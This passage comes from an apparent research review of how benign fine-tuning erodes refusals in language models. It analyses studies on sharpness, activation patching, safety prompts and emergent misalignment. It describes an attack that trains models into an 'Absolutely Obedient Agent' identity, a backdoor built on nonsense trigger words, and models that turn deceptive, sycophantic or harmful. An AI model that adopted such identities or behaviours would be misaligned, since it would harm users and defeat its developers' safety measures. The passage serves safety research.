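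However, the loss of refusals may itself have caused the rise in sharpness. The estimate uses the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, which grows as the refusal becomes less likely. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that word's score is 0.01. At a probability of 0.50, the gradient is 0.50, and because the estimate multiplies gradients together, that word's contribution grows 2,500-fold. The hundredfold drop after safety training could likewise come from refusals becoming more likely, especially as the 100 prompts came from the safety training data. An estimate averaged over the model's own answers would depend much less on how likely the fixed refusal was.

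By the formula above, a flat model should be hard to damage, but the models with extra safety training were very flat before the benign fine-tuning and still lost most of their refusals. The sharpness measured afterwards shows how fragile the remaining refusals are, but it can't by itself explain how the others were lost. The location of the rise is more informative, since the sharpness for refusals fell in the middle layers and rose only near the output.

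### A refusal signal that survives but loses

Guo and colleagues next measured more directly how the fine-tuned model computes its response to a harmful request. They took the residual stream just before the first word of the answer and converted it, after each layer, into scores for possible next tokens, which the network normally does only after the last layer. They then subtracted the highest score among a set of compliance tokens from the highest score among a set of refusal tokens, so a positive margin means that the top refusal token outscores the top compliance token at that layer.

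In an invented example, the best refusal token scores 14 before fine-tuning and the best compliance token scores 9. The margin is +5, so the model is about 148 times as likely to start with the refusal token as with the compliance token. After fine-tuning, the refusal token scores 13 and the compliance token 16. The refusal score has hardly changed, but the margin is now −3, so the compliance token is about 20 times as likely as the refusal token.

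In the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers after benign fine-tuning, but the compliance score rose earlier and reached a higher level. "Stripping off" describes this poorly, since the tendency to refuse seems to remain but to be outweighed by a stronger tendency to answer.

Raw scores can mislead, because only the differences between them affect the model's output. If fine-tuning raised the scores of all common opening words, the refusal score could be high even if the model had not detected any harm. A refusal score that still rose much more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones would be good evidence that the model still marked the harmful ones as something to refuse.

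The result fits both readings, because either a habit of answering at once or a greater eagerness to help could overtake the refusal.

### What patching the last layer can prove

To test whether the late layers cause the change, Guo and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same harmful prompt, copied the residual stream at one layer from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, and let the fine-tuned model continue from there. They measured the effect of patching at layer ℓ as

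effect(ℓ) = (m_ℓ − m_fine-tuned) / (m_aligned − m_fine-tuned)

where m_ℓ is the final margin after the patch, and the other two terms are the unpatched margins. An effect of 1 means that a single patch restored the whole difference.

Patching the final layer gave an effect of 0.969. In the invented example, this would move the margin from −3 to about +4.75, close to the original +5. Copying the fine-tuned model's state into the aligned model instead made the margin negative. From these results, the researchers conclude that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause of the lost refusals.

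But a number close to 1 is almost guaranteed, because after the last layer the network only rescales the vector and multiplies it by one matrix to get the scores. Copying the aligned model's final state into the fine-tuned model therefore copies nearly everything that determines the first word. If fine-tuning had changed only layer 5, the effect would still pass through every later layer, and replacing the state after layer 32 would still restore the refusal. The missing 3.1% is mostly evidence that the final rescaling and matrix changed little. Turning the margin negative in the aligned model is no more informative, for the same reason.

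Results from the earlier layers could show much more about where the change began, but Guo and colleagues report them only as a curve. The effect of patching rises with depth and becomes dominant at the final layer. If fine-tuning had changed only the last layer's computation, patching earlier layers should have had almost no effect, because the altered layer would still have turned the restored signal into compliance. A gradual rise suggests that the change built up over several layers.

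Even the curve is hard to interpret, because the patch covered only one token position. Later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's states for all the earlier tokens in the prompt, so patching an early layer could fail even if the damage started there. Patching every position would remove this problem. Swapping weights would be better still, for example by giving the fine-tuned model the aligned model's last few layers and checking whether its refusals came back. The sharpness results make late layers plausible, but the patching adds little to that evidence.

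### How quickly refusals return

Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to restore a model's refusals after fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000 harmless examples. They take this as evidence that the model's internal representations of harm had survived the fine-tuning.

But ten examples might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never had it, since Zhou and colleagues' base model learned to handle most sensitive prompts safely from 13 refusals. To show that something survived, one would have to find that the damaged model learned to refuse faster than a similar model that had never done so.

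The repair may also have made the models refuse too much. A model that refuses every request scores 0% on a test of harmful requests, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often the repaired models refused harmless ones. They did check general ability after the 50-example repairs, and most scores changed little, but two of the eight repaired models lost more than ten points on BoolQ, the yes-or-no reading test. Both had received the 10,000 extra refusals and then full fine-tuning. Multiple-choice scores wouldn't necessarily reveal excessive refusal, because researchers usually compute them from the probabilities of the listed options, not from a written reply.

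Writing "I'm sorry" at the start of the answer also restored many refusals, with no further training.

| Llama model after 100 Alpaca examples | Without the prefix | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| With 256 extra refusals in its safety training | 85.7% | 34.9% |
| With about 10,000 extra refusals | 59.6% | 2.1% |

An apology similar to the fixed prefix also makes a base model much safer, even though a base model has had no safety training to preserve. Guo and colleagues treat the prefix's effect as evidence that safety knowledge survived in the model, because the prefix itself contains none, but the effect alone doesn't show this. The difference between the two rows is better evidence. Both models had the same prefix and benign training, yet the prefix removed nearly all the harmful answers from the model trained on the larger set of refusals and only about three fifths from the other.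 Something from the larger set must have survived, though it may just have been the habit of finishing a refusal once it had begun.

Quick recovery of refusals after training on a few examples of refusal does not favour the view that fine-tuning strips off a refusal layer, since those examples might also restore a careful character. A repair that used no refusals could help distinguish the two views. Someone could train the fine-tuned model on ten of the original assistant's answers to harmless questions, including its usual courtesies and cautions. If refusals returned, it would be hard to regard them as separate from the assistant's character. If they did not, that would be weaker evidence for a separate layer, because ten answers might be too few to restore the character.

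Harmless clinical questions made Guan and colleagues' damaged model somewhat safer, but perhaps only by overwriting a bad habit, so the result doesn't clearly support the view that benign fine-tuning shifts an assistant's character.

### Why updates might drift into refusal

The loss of refusal is more puzzling because refusal is compact. If refusal depends on a few directions among billions, training for an unrelated task should almost always miss them. A random update to n weights has, on average, d/n of its squared length in any given set of d perpendicular directions, which is one part in 30 million for 100 directions and 3 billion weights.

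Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that an update can start out clear of the safety-critical directions and still bend into them. Let θ* be the aligned model's weights and g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at that point. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g

The first term is a straight line, which may miss the safety-critical directions entirely. The second comes from the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, which changes the gradient as the weights move. If the second term points partly into the safety-critical directions, the drift into them grows with t². Damage grows with the square of the drift, so it would grow with t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply the early damage by 16. If the gradient had pointed into those directions from the start, the damage would grow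 with t², and doubling the time would multiply it by four.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable under these conditions. The mathematics supports that, but it does not show how often the conditions hold. The essential condition is that the fine-tuning path bends towards safety-critical directions. They did not measure this bend because doing so would take too much computation for models of this size.

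Instead they computed an overlap score, which measures how far the final weight change lies in the directions to which safe answers are most sensitive. This tests where training ended up, but not whether curvature caused it. They fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and had a judge rate the harmfulness of the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice produced high overlap and harmfulness scores. Ordinary datasets such as Samsum mostly produced lower scores on both.

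The overlap score failed on the benign case that most needs explaining. Springer and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples chosen with He and colleagues' gradient method, and the model's average harmfulness rose from 1.11 to 3.70. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised it to only 1.76. Yet the overlap score didn't clearly separate the chosen examples from the ordinary data, and with LoRA it showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from compressing the weight changes could explain the first failure, and that LoRA may need the curvature term that they couldn't compute.

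Their results also show that benign training doesn't always do harm. After LoRA training on either Samsum or school arithmetic, the Llama model's harmfulness was 1.10, practically the same as before. But LoRA training on the same arithmetic raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.63, nearly as high as after bad medical advice (3.92). A theory of how refusal is lost has to explain why the same training barely affects one model and badly damages another. Different degrees of bending could explain this, but without a measurement of the bending, this is only a possibility.

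Warm-up is harder for the theory to explain. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a short warm-up prevented nearly all the damage from training on conversation summaries. Under the theory, starting slowly should only delay the damage, because Springer and colleagues treat training as a smooth path along which the learning rate sets only the speed. Real training takes separate steps, and large early ones can apparently push the model off a path that smaller steps would have followed safely.

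The geometric evidence also doesn't show which of the two readings is correct. Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a collection of skills, each with its own sensitive directions. If the directions for refusal overlap heavily with those for candour or caution, an update that damages one will tend to damage the others, but if they hardly overlap, refusal can disappear alone. The overlap scores can't distinguish these cases because they covered only safe answers.

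### Whether protecting the geometry protects refusals

If sharpness near the output causes the model to lose refusals, training that avoids sharp regions should preserve them. Guo and colleagues tested this with ASAM, a method that steers training toward weights where small disturbances raise the training loss very little. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI after full fine-tuning on Alpaca.

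| Model | 100 examples, ordinary | 100 examples, ASAM | 5,000 examples, ordinary | 5,000 examples, ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.4% | 63.3% | 71.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama with 10,000 extra refusals | 59.6% | 42.1% | 67.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6% | 32.7% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen with 10,000 extra refusals | 67.5% | 24.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% |

After 100 examples, ASAM helped Qwen a good deal but Llama much less. After 5,000, it helped neither ordinary chat model much, although it still protected the copies with extra refusals. These results give the sharpness account some support, but ASAM flattens the loss on the new task, which is a different quantity from the sharpness of refusals. It may have worked simply by making training gentler.

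*RefusalGuard* protects the activations more directly. It freezes the original model and learns small edits to its hidden states for the new task. For each edited layer, it first identifies a small set of directions that control refusal in the aligned model. During training, it penalises only the part of each edit that lies along those directions. The paper reports attack success rates close to those of the original aligned models and competitive performance on tasks such as school arithmetic.

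That is what we would expect if fine-tuning destroyed refusals by disturbing these directions. But any penalty on the edits also keeps the model closer to its starting point. To support the causal claim, the penalty must preserve refusals better than an equally strong penalty on randomly chosen directions.

The paper's measurements of the damage itself come from a model trained on ten harmful examples. In that model, harmful requests activated the original refusal directions progressively less, and the directions shifted as the attack success rate rose. Guo and colleagues, however, found a refusal signal that survived benign training. Harmful examples may erase more of the refusal mechanism than harmless ones do, although the two studies also measured it differently.

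Protecting activations could well work where Wei and colleagues' frozen weights failed. A frozen weight still receives input from earlier layers, so its output can change if training changes those layers. Later layers can also override that output. Refusal can therefore depend on much of the network even if removing a small part of the network is enough to disable it.

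## Changing the assistant's stated identity and prompt

Measurements inside a network can help locate the damage from fine-tuning, but it is hard to tell from them whether the model lost its habit of refusing or its character changed. Two groups addressed that question more directly by changing the text that describes the assistant. Qi and colleagues trained models to take on a new identity, and Lyu and colleagues varied the prompt during and after fine-tuning.

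### Ten conversations with an obedient agent

Qi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break a model's safety with data that a company's screening would let through. They wrote ten short conversations by hand, none with toxic content. Each has the same system prompt, which tells the model that it is no longer ChatGPT but AOA (Absolutely Obedient Agent) and must follow the user without deviation. In five of them, the user asks the model about itself, and it replies that it will carry out any instruction without judging it. In the other five, it does a harmless task, such as explaining gravity, after a fixed opening in which it agrees, gives its name and announces the answer. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the researchers' GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten.

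The attacker means to weaken safety, so this isn't benign fine-tuning. It is still relevant to harmless data because the requests and answers are about as innocent as Alpaca's and mostly teach the model the assistant's identity. The table gives harmfulness rates on HEx-PHI.

| Model | Before training | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
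| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

Llama was trained on all ten conversations in one batch, so each epoch was a single update. After three epochs, it fully answered more than half of the harmful instructions. When the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs were the same, Llama fully answered 72.1% of them after training on these conversations, compared with 50.0% after training on ten openly harmful examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the openly harmful examples had the larger effect.

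The system prompt alone can't explain these results, because the same prompt usually led to refusals before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had prepared its model for this kind of role-playing trick.

Of the 2023 results, this one supports the character reading most strongly. None of the examples showed a crime for the models to imitate, yet the models helped with crimes, as a speaker who claims to judge nothing presumably would.

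### Four changes at once

But the experiment changed at least four things at once. It gave the model a new name, told it to obey, and taught it a fixed opening that agrees to the task. The test then repeated the new identity in the system prompt. It also put every harmful instruction in the same template as the five harmless tasks, addressing the agent by name and ordering it to carry out the instruction.

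The name is the least likely cause, since a new name alone implies nothing about crime. But the agent describes itself in terms that almost explicitly rule out refusal, so a defender of the removal reading can say that these descriptions directly targeted the habit of refusing. The fixed opening also sits where a refusal would start. An experiment with numbered lists by He and colleagues showed that even smaller changes to an opening can weaken refusal.

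The repeated prompt also raises the possibility that the models became harmful mainly when a prompt called up the new identity. An audit in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) supports this. An AI agent tested a model after identity training and found harmful behaviour in 2.33% of cases under a standard system prompt, but in 51.00% under the obedient-agent prompt. The original model's rate under the obedient-agent prompt was 5.33%, so the high rate required both the training and the prompt.

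The training seems to have added a second character, or at least a second way of answering, that the right prompt brings out. The model still refused under a standard prompt, and its usual assistant hadn't turned into the obedient agent. The pattern therefore doesn't fit the simple form of either reading, that fine-tuning strips off a refusal layer or that it shifts the assistant's character. This is only one automated audit, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

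A prompt can have this effect without describing a character. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 100 ordinary harmful requests and to give harmful answers to 100 others that ended in three nonsense words. Its harmfulness rate was then 4.2% without the nonsense words and 63.3% with them. But this training took 100 harmful answers, while the obedient identity took ten harmless conversations, so the identity's meaning probably contributed to its effect.

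Identity training and ordinary benign training also seem to do their damage differently. Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with LoRA and two similar methods, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning, which had done about as much damage as LoRA on Alpaca. On the identity data, LoRA gave a harmfulness rate of 67.3%, LLaMA-Adapter 13.9% and prefix tuning 0%. The last two rates were low even though the researchers had searched for the most damaging settings on that data. Treating the obedient agent as a model of what happens when a developer trains on Alpaca is therefore risky.

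Adding a few refusals to the training data prevented much of the effect. With three safety examples added to the ten conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after ten epochs was 43.3% instead of 87.3%, and with ten it was 13.0%. Both readings can explain this, because each refusal example reinforces the habit of refusing and also contradicts the claim that the agent obeys everyone.

### Separating the identity from the opening

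A researcher could distinguish the effects of the identity and the opening by training copies of one model on the same harmless tasks and varying the two separately. The researcher would then test each copy on harmful requests twice, once with the model's ordinary prompt and once with the prompt used in its training.

| Identity in training | Fixed, agreeing opening? | Removal reading predicts | Character reading predicts |
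|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient agent | Yes (the 2023 design) | Large loss of refusal | Large loss |
| Obedient agent | No, answers start in varied ways | Small loss | Large loss |
| Careful agent with a new name | Yes | Large loss | Small loss |
| None | Yes | Large loss | Small loss, unless the opening itself suggests an eager speaker |

The careful agent is the most informative case. Its answers would open with the same agreement, but it would describe itself as someone who thinks about consequences. The obedient agent should never mention refusing or judging, because then the training would act on refusal directly, and a large loss of refusals would fit both readings. It could instead show its obedience by, for example, writing a bad poem exactly as ordered.

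*Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) has part of this design. It presents data for ordinary tasks, such as PIQA's questions about everyday physical situations, in four formats: the one normally recommended for the dataset, the obedient-agent format, another altered format called AutoIF, and AutoIF combined with the obedient agent. Since the task stays the same, the comparison can show how much damage the obedient-agent format adds. But the design has no careful agent with the same opening, so it can't fully separate the effect of the identity from the effect of the words that introduce it.

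### Identity training with the opening held in place

Qi and colleagues used the identity data again in 2024 to test the constrained loss, which limits how much fine-tuning changes the first five tokens of an answer. Ten examples were too few to fill their batches of 64, so they extended the set by hand to 100 in the same format and trained for 25 epochs. They used both the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat and the copy they had taught to refuse partway through a harmful answer.

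| Training on the identity data | Ordinary chat model | Copy trained on late refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Warm-up only | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Constraint only | 69.6% | 28.8% |
| Constraint and warm-up | 8.1% | 3.0% |

In the ordinary chat model, a warm-up prevented a little under half of the damage from the identity data. It had prevented nearly all the damage from conversation summaries and none from openly harmful examples, so the identity data fell between harmless and harmful data. Abrupt early updates seem to explain part of the damage, and the rest presumably comes from the data steadily pushing the model towards compliance.

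The opening tokens also matter. With a warm-up and a weak constraint on every token, the rate was 41.6%. Tightening only the constraint on the first five tokens lowered it to 8.1%. Gemma's rate fell from 83.6% after ordinary training to 9.1% with the constraint and warm-up.

Most refusals survived when the opening could hardly change, and either reading could explain this. On the removal reading, the constraint may have protected the usual start of a refusal. But in this dataset the opening also announces the new identity. Most of the agent's answers about itself start with its name, and its answers to tasks agree and then begin the same introduction. If the original model was unlikely to introduce itself as the obedient agent, the constrained model probably was too, so the constraint may instead have kept the new character from appearing at all.

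Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the harmfulness rate, but they might by asking the constrained model who it is. If it called itself the obedient agent and still refused harmful requests, that would suggest refusal is separable from the identity. Researchers could also begin the model's answers with the agent's introduction and see whether it then complied with harmful requests.

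The result for the copy trained on late refusals is hard to explain by the opening of the answer alone. Before the identity training, this copy rarely continued a harmful answer even when the researchers had started one for it, so a compliant opening should not have been enough to make it comply. Yet ordinary training on the identity data raised its compliance rate to 53.9%. The training may also have weakened the late refusals, which Zhang and colleagues found easy to lose. Or an obedient identity may affect how the model continues an answer as well as how it starts one.

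### A safety prompt in training and in use

Lyu and colleagues studied prompts that developers use to strengthen refusals, unlike the obedient-agent prompt, which was meant to weaken them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for six epochs on GSM8K, a dataset of school arithmetic problems, and tried each combination of training prompt and test prompt. The plain prompt contained only the chat markers and the question. The safety prompt, written by Meta, describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant and tells it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content.

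To measure harm, the researchers wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. They chose these categories because fine-tuned models often fail on them. The table gives harmfulness rates on these requests. The Llama results after training are averages over three runs, while those for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral-7B-Instruct come from one run each.

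| Prompt in training | Prompt in use | Llama | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | Plain | 2.75% | 27.25% | 50.00% |
| Not fine-tuned | Safety | 0.00% | 0.75% | 4.50% |
| Plain | Plain | 11.00% | 22.75% | 77.25% |
| Plain | Safety | 1.08% | 4.50% | 19.00% |
| Safety | Plain | 6.83% | 36.25% | 74.00% |
| Safety | Safety | 18.08% | 27.00% | 48.00% |

For all three models, leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it in use worked best. Llama fine-tuned this way scored 30.0% on arithmetic, lower than the 33.5% it scored with the safety prompt present throughout, but higher than the original model's 20.3% with the plain prompt.

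The policy also worked after training on 600,000 examples from OpenOrca, a reasoning dataset. Llama's rate was 36.25% with the plain prompt in both training and use, 21.50% with the safety prompt in both, and 2.50% with the safety prompt only in use. Training on ChatDoctor, a set of patient-doctor conversations, did little damage under any of these prompts, with rates no higher than 3.75%.

The Llama model trained with the safety prompt was more harmful with that prompt (18.08%) than with the plain one (6.83%), so a safety prompt does not always push a model towards refusing. Fine-tuning had done the most damage under the wording used in training, even though that wording asks for safety.

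GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved more as if it had learned to ignore the safety prompt. Before fine-tuning, the prompt lowered its rate from 27.25% to 0.75%. After fine-tuning with the prompt, its rate with the prompt was 27.00%, almost the same as the original model's rate without it. Solving arithmetic problems doesn't require the safety instructions, so a model can learn the task while ignoring them. But the prompt still had some effect, because the fine-tuned model's rate worsened to 36.25% when the researchers removed it.

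For Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on sums under a prompt describing a careful, respectful assistant did more damage than training on the same sums under a plain prompt, when each model was tested with the prompt it was trained on. This is hard to explain on a simple character reading, because such an assistant would happily solve a sum, so doing so shouldn't suggest a careless speaker.

How much training had to change the model may be a better explanation for Llama. With the safety prompt, the original model solved only 6.5% of the problems, so it needed a much larger change than with the plain prompt. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

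### Whether a prompt recalls a character or cues refusal

Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand why adding the safety prompt after fine-tuning works so well. Showing whether it brings back the careful assistant or merely cues a refusal would require a prompt that describes the assistant without mentioning safety.

One of the other prompts they tried, the default for the MPT family of chat models, comes close. It describes only a conversation with an AI assistant that gives helpful and honest answers. They trained Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo on arithmetic with the plain prompt, then added this one when using the models, and they report that it preserved safety while keeping much of the gain in arithmetic. In Llama, a neutral prompt from Alpaca, which merely asks for a response that completes the request, raised the rate from 11.00% to 20.50%, so the effect doesn't come from having just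 any system prompt. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the neutral prompt helped, lowering the rate from 22.75% to 6.75%, so for that model the comparison is weaker evidence about identity.

This is probably the study's best evidence for the character reading, but the words "helpful" and "honest" also appear at the start of Meta's safety prompt, so the model may connect them with refusing. Meta's training method makes that connection harder to interpret. In one stage, Meta used safety prompts to produce safe answers and then trained Llama on those answers without the prompts. The model learned to behave by default as the prompts described, which is close to acquiring a character from a description. Whether it also learned to refuse when the description appears in its prompt depends on the rest of its training.

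The chat markers provide a similar test, because they set up the assistant's turn without describing anyone. Lyu and colleagues also trained Llama on arithmetic without the markers. Its harmfulness rate was 40.08% when they tested it without the markers too, and 7.83% when they put them back. Switching to another format without markers lowered the rate only to 29.50%, so a mismatch with the training format alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the markers also surrounded the requests on which Llama originally learned to refuse, so restoring them could bring back the assistant or just the conditions under which it used to refuse.

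Other prompts cue refusal more explicitly. For the Llama model trained with Meta's safety prompt, replacing that prompt with one that tells the assistant to be responsible, before and after each question, lowered the rate from 18.08% to 6.92%. A prompt containing one example of a refused request for bomb instructions lowered it further, to 1.58%. Demonstrating refusal was thus more effective than describing a responsible assistant, which fits the removal reading slightly better. However, the demonstration also resembled the training prompt less, which may explain its larger effect.

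Disguised requests give the clearest sign that a safety prompt restores more than a narrow habit. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that begin as arithmetic problems and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. With the plain prompt, the original Llama model failed on 4% of them, and the model trained on arithmetic failed on 22%. Mixing 2,483 safety examples into the training cut failures on the direct requests in DirectHarm4 to 0.25%, below the original model's rate, but cut failures on the disguised requests only to 14%. Adding the safety prompt when the model was used reduced failures on the disguised requests to 5% without the safety examples and 4% with them.

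So the examples mostly restored refusals of requests that resembled them, while the prompt also helped with other requests. On the character reading, the prompt could have brought back an assistant with some judgement. But the prompt also lists kinds of harmful content, which could trigger a refusal however the user disguises the request, and the disguised requests were all variations on one theme. Repeating the test with the MPT prompt, which doesn't list any harms, would show whether describing an honest assistant is enough to restore these refusals.

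## Whether the rest of the character changes too

If benign fine-tuning shifts an assistant's character, the change should also appear in its answers to harmless requests. The model might flatter users more, admit ignorance less often or express different values. The most direct test is to measure refusals and other traits in the same model before and after fine-tuning.

Such a test has four possible outcomes. If the model loses refusals and keeps its other traits, the removal reading is right about that model. If its other traits change as well, the result favours the character reading, unless the model has just become less capable. A model that keeps refusing but becomes, say, less honest would show that character can shift without affecting refusal. If nothing changes, the training was probably too light to distinguish the two readings.

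### Emergent misalignment and its control models

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity.

A control model trained to accept harmful requests complied with them much more readily than this model did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to innocent questions. So a model can lose its refusals without becoming malicious in general, and it can become malicious while still refusing many harmful requests.

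The control's training data, though, included harmful requests with compliant answers, which directly train the model to stop refusing, so this was not benign fine-tuning. The control shows that a model can stop refusing without the rest of its character changing, but not that harmless data has this effect.

Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the broad misconduct did not appear in two other controls. One used training data made up of secure code, which is benign. The other used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for educational purposes.

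The educational control is good evidence for part of the character reading. Both datasets contained the same answers, so the format of the answers cannot explain why only one dataset did damage. The datasets differed in the kind of person who would give those answers, a teacher in one and a saboteur in the other. He et al. found nearly the reverse with harmless data, where changing the format of the answers did damage although the implied speaker stayed much the same. The character reading may therefore explain emergent misalignment well and still be wrong about ordinary benign fine-tuning.

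### Eight behaviours measured separately

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured refusal alongside eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), discrimination and dangerous content. They used LoRA to train eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, such as insecure code and wrong financial advice. They tested the models on 3,202 items, leaving out those on the same subject as the training data.

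Their score for each behaviour is

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of coherent answers that show the behaviour. The score measures how much of the remaining room for misconduct the model has used up. If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 77% afterwards, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for six of the models.

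| Model | Deception (Δ) | Sycophancy (Δ) | Dangerous content (Δ) | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 | −6.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 | −4.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 | −2.8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 | +2.5 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 | +3.8 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 | +0.9 points |

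All three Gemma models became considerably more deceptive, even though they refused slightly more often on average. The averages could hide larger changes in refusal that cancel out between datasets, and the refusal rate covers the benchmark's prompts in general, not just harmful requests. Ministral and Gemma-3-4B also lost about six points of general ability, so some of their apparent misconduct may just be mistakes.

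For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. Misconduct hardly rose in these models. This is evidence that training on harmless answers need not change an assistant's character, but the training was gentle, with one epoch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The controls probably kept their refusals too, because a refusal counts as a good outcome for four of the eight behaviours, including dangerous content. If so, we can't learn from these models what happens to other traits when a model loses its refusals.

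The study's results are also a reason for caution about Betley and colleagues' control. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with a single score based on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, that score was 0.00 after training on insecure code, even though the Δ for discrimination was 0.18. It was also 0.00 after training on wrong mathematics, where the Δ for deception was 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A model trained to accept harmful requests might therefore look normal on such questions and still have changed in some other way.

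Harmless examples can also change a character if researchers choose them for that purpose. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which training on individually innocuous examples produced emergent misalignment. The examples included facts that together imply a particular persona, and unusual aesthetic preferences. These results are weaker evidence about the effects of training on Alpaca or school arithmetic, which nobody designed to suggest one kind of person.

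### Erosion back towards the base model

Giordani argues that training on insecure code wears away the effects of earlier alignment training, so emergent misalignment is the base model's behaviour coming back rather than a new character. If benign fine-tuning did the same more slowly, lost refusals would be an early sign that the other effects of alignment training were wearing away too.

Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after training on insecure code. One test measured the probability of an answer in which the assistant expresses a wish to kill dangerous people. This probability was similar in the base and insecure-code models and much lower in the aligned model. After the words "I wish I could", likely continuations included "help" in the aligned model, and "control" and "erase" in the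 other two.

To look for the same pattern inside the models, Giordani averaged each model's activations over the insecure-code examples and defined an alignment direction at each layer ℓ:

v_ℓ = μ_ℓ(aligned) − μ_ℓ(base)

Along this direction, the insecure-code model was close to the aligned model in the early layers and moved towards the base model in the deeper ones.

But a model can move towards the base model along one line without becoming like it overall. Suppose that on a two-dimensional map the base model is at (0, 0), the aligned model at (10, 0) and the insecure-code model at (4, 30). Horizontally, the insecure-code model has gone more than half of the way from the aligned model back to the base model, yet it is far from both. To show that it had become like the base model, Giordani would need to measure the full distance between the models' activations, or compare their behaviour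 on a wide range of questions.

Giordani's comparison of training signals has a similar problem. For the aligned model, the gradients from insecure code and from the educational version were often perpendicular or opposed, which Giordani takes as a sign that the model responds to the intent behind the code. But Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. If this was the mean over both datasets, subtracting it could have created much of the opposition. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

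Refusals are the biggest problem for the erosion account. Base models comply with many harmful requests, so a model returning to that state should lose refusals early. But Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model still refused much more than their control did, and Domingues and colleagues found only small average changes in refusal. Giordani didn't test refusals. Erosion could still be part of the explanation if alignment training instils several traits and insecure code wears away some faster than others, but then the change is no longer a simple return to the base model.

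### Persona measurements after ordinary fine-tuning

*Objective Matters* comes closest to testing which of the two readings is right, because it tracks both resistance to harmful requests and other traits as models train on ordinary tasks. It compares six training objectives on the same data, including ordinary supervised training and one that adds a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions.

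The study measured character by the probability the model gave to answers that fit the Dark Triad traits. After ordinary training on school arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored clearly higher on these traits only when trained on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. The model also became easier to jailbreak as training went on, and the training objectives already differed on that measure at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens.

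Resistance to harmful requests and some other traits did change together after enough ordinary training, as the character reading predicts. But truthfulness, toxicity, gender bias and scores on a test of emotional understanding mostly stayed stable, even though someone who became more narcissistic and manipulative would presumably also become less truthful. The study used the same test for truthfulness and sycophancy, so it could easily have missed a new tendency to flatter users.

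The other objectives suggest that refusal and character can change separately. In inoculation prompting, half of the training prompts explicitly ask for some bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will show it only on request. According to the study, this protected the model from jailbreaks, which succeeded 9.3% of the time after 800,000 tokens, but the dark traits increased about as much as under ordinary training.

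This result is less certain than it sounds. Averaged over all attacks and training budgets, the jailbreak rate on the arithmetic task was 10.1% with inoculation prompting and 8.5% with ordinary training. The advantage of inoculation prompting may appear only late in training or under some of the attacks. With the KL penalty, the dark traits didn't increase measurably, yet the average jailbreak rate was the highest, at 11.5%. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that a changing persona makes the models easier to jailbreak.

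(Two more objectives, direct preference optimisation and a related method called ORPO, used unsafe answers as examples of what to avoid. The training in those runs was therefore not purely benign.)

#### Directions for traits and for the Assistant

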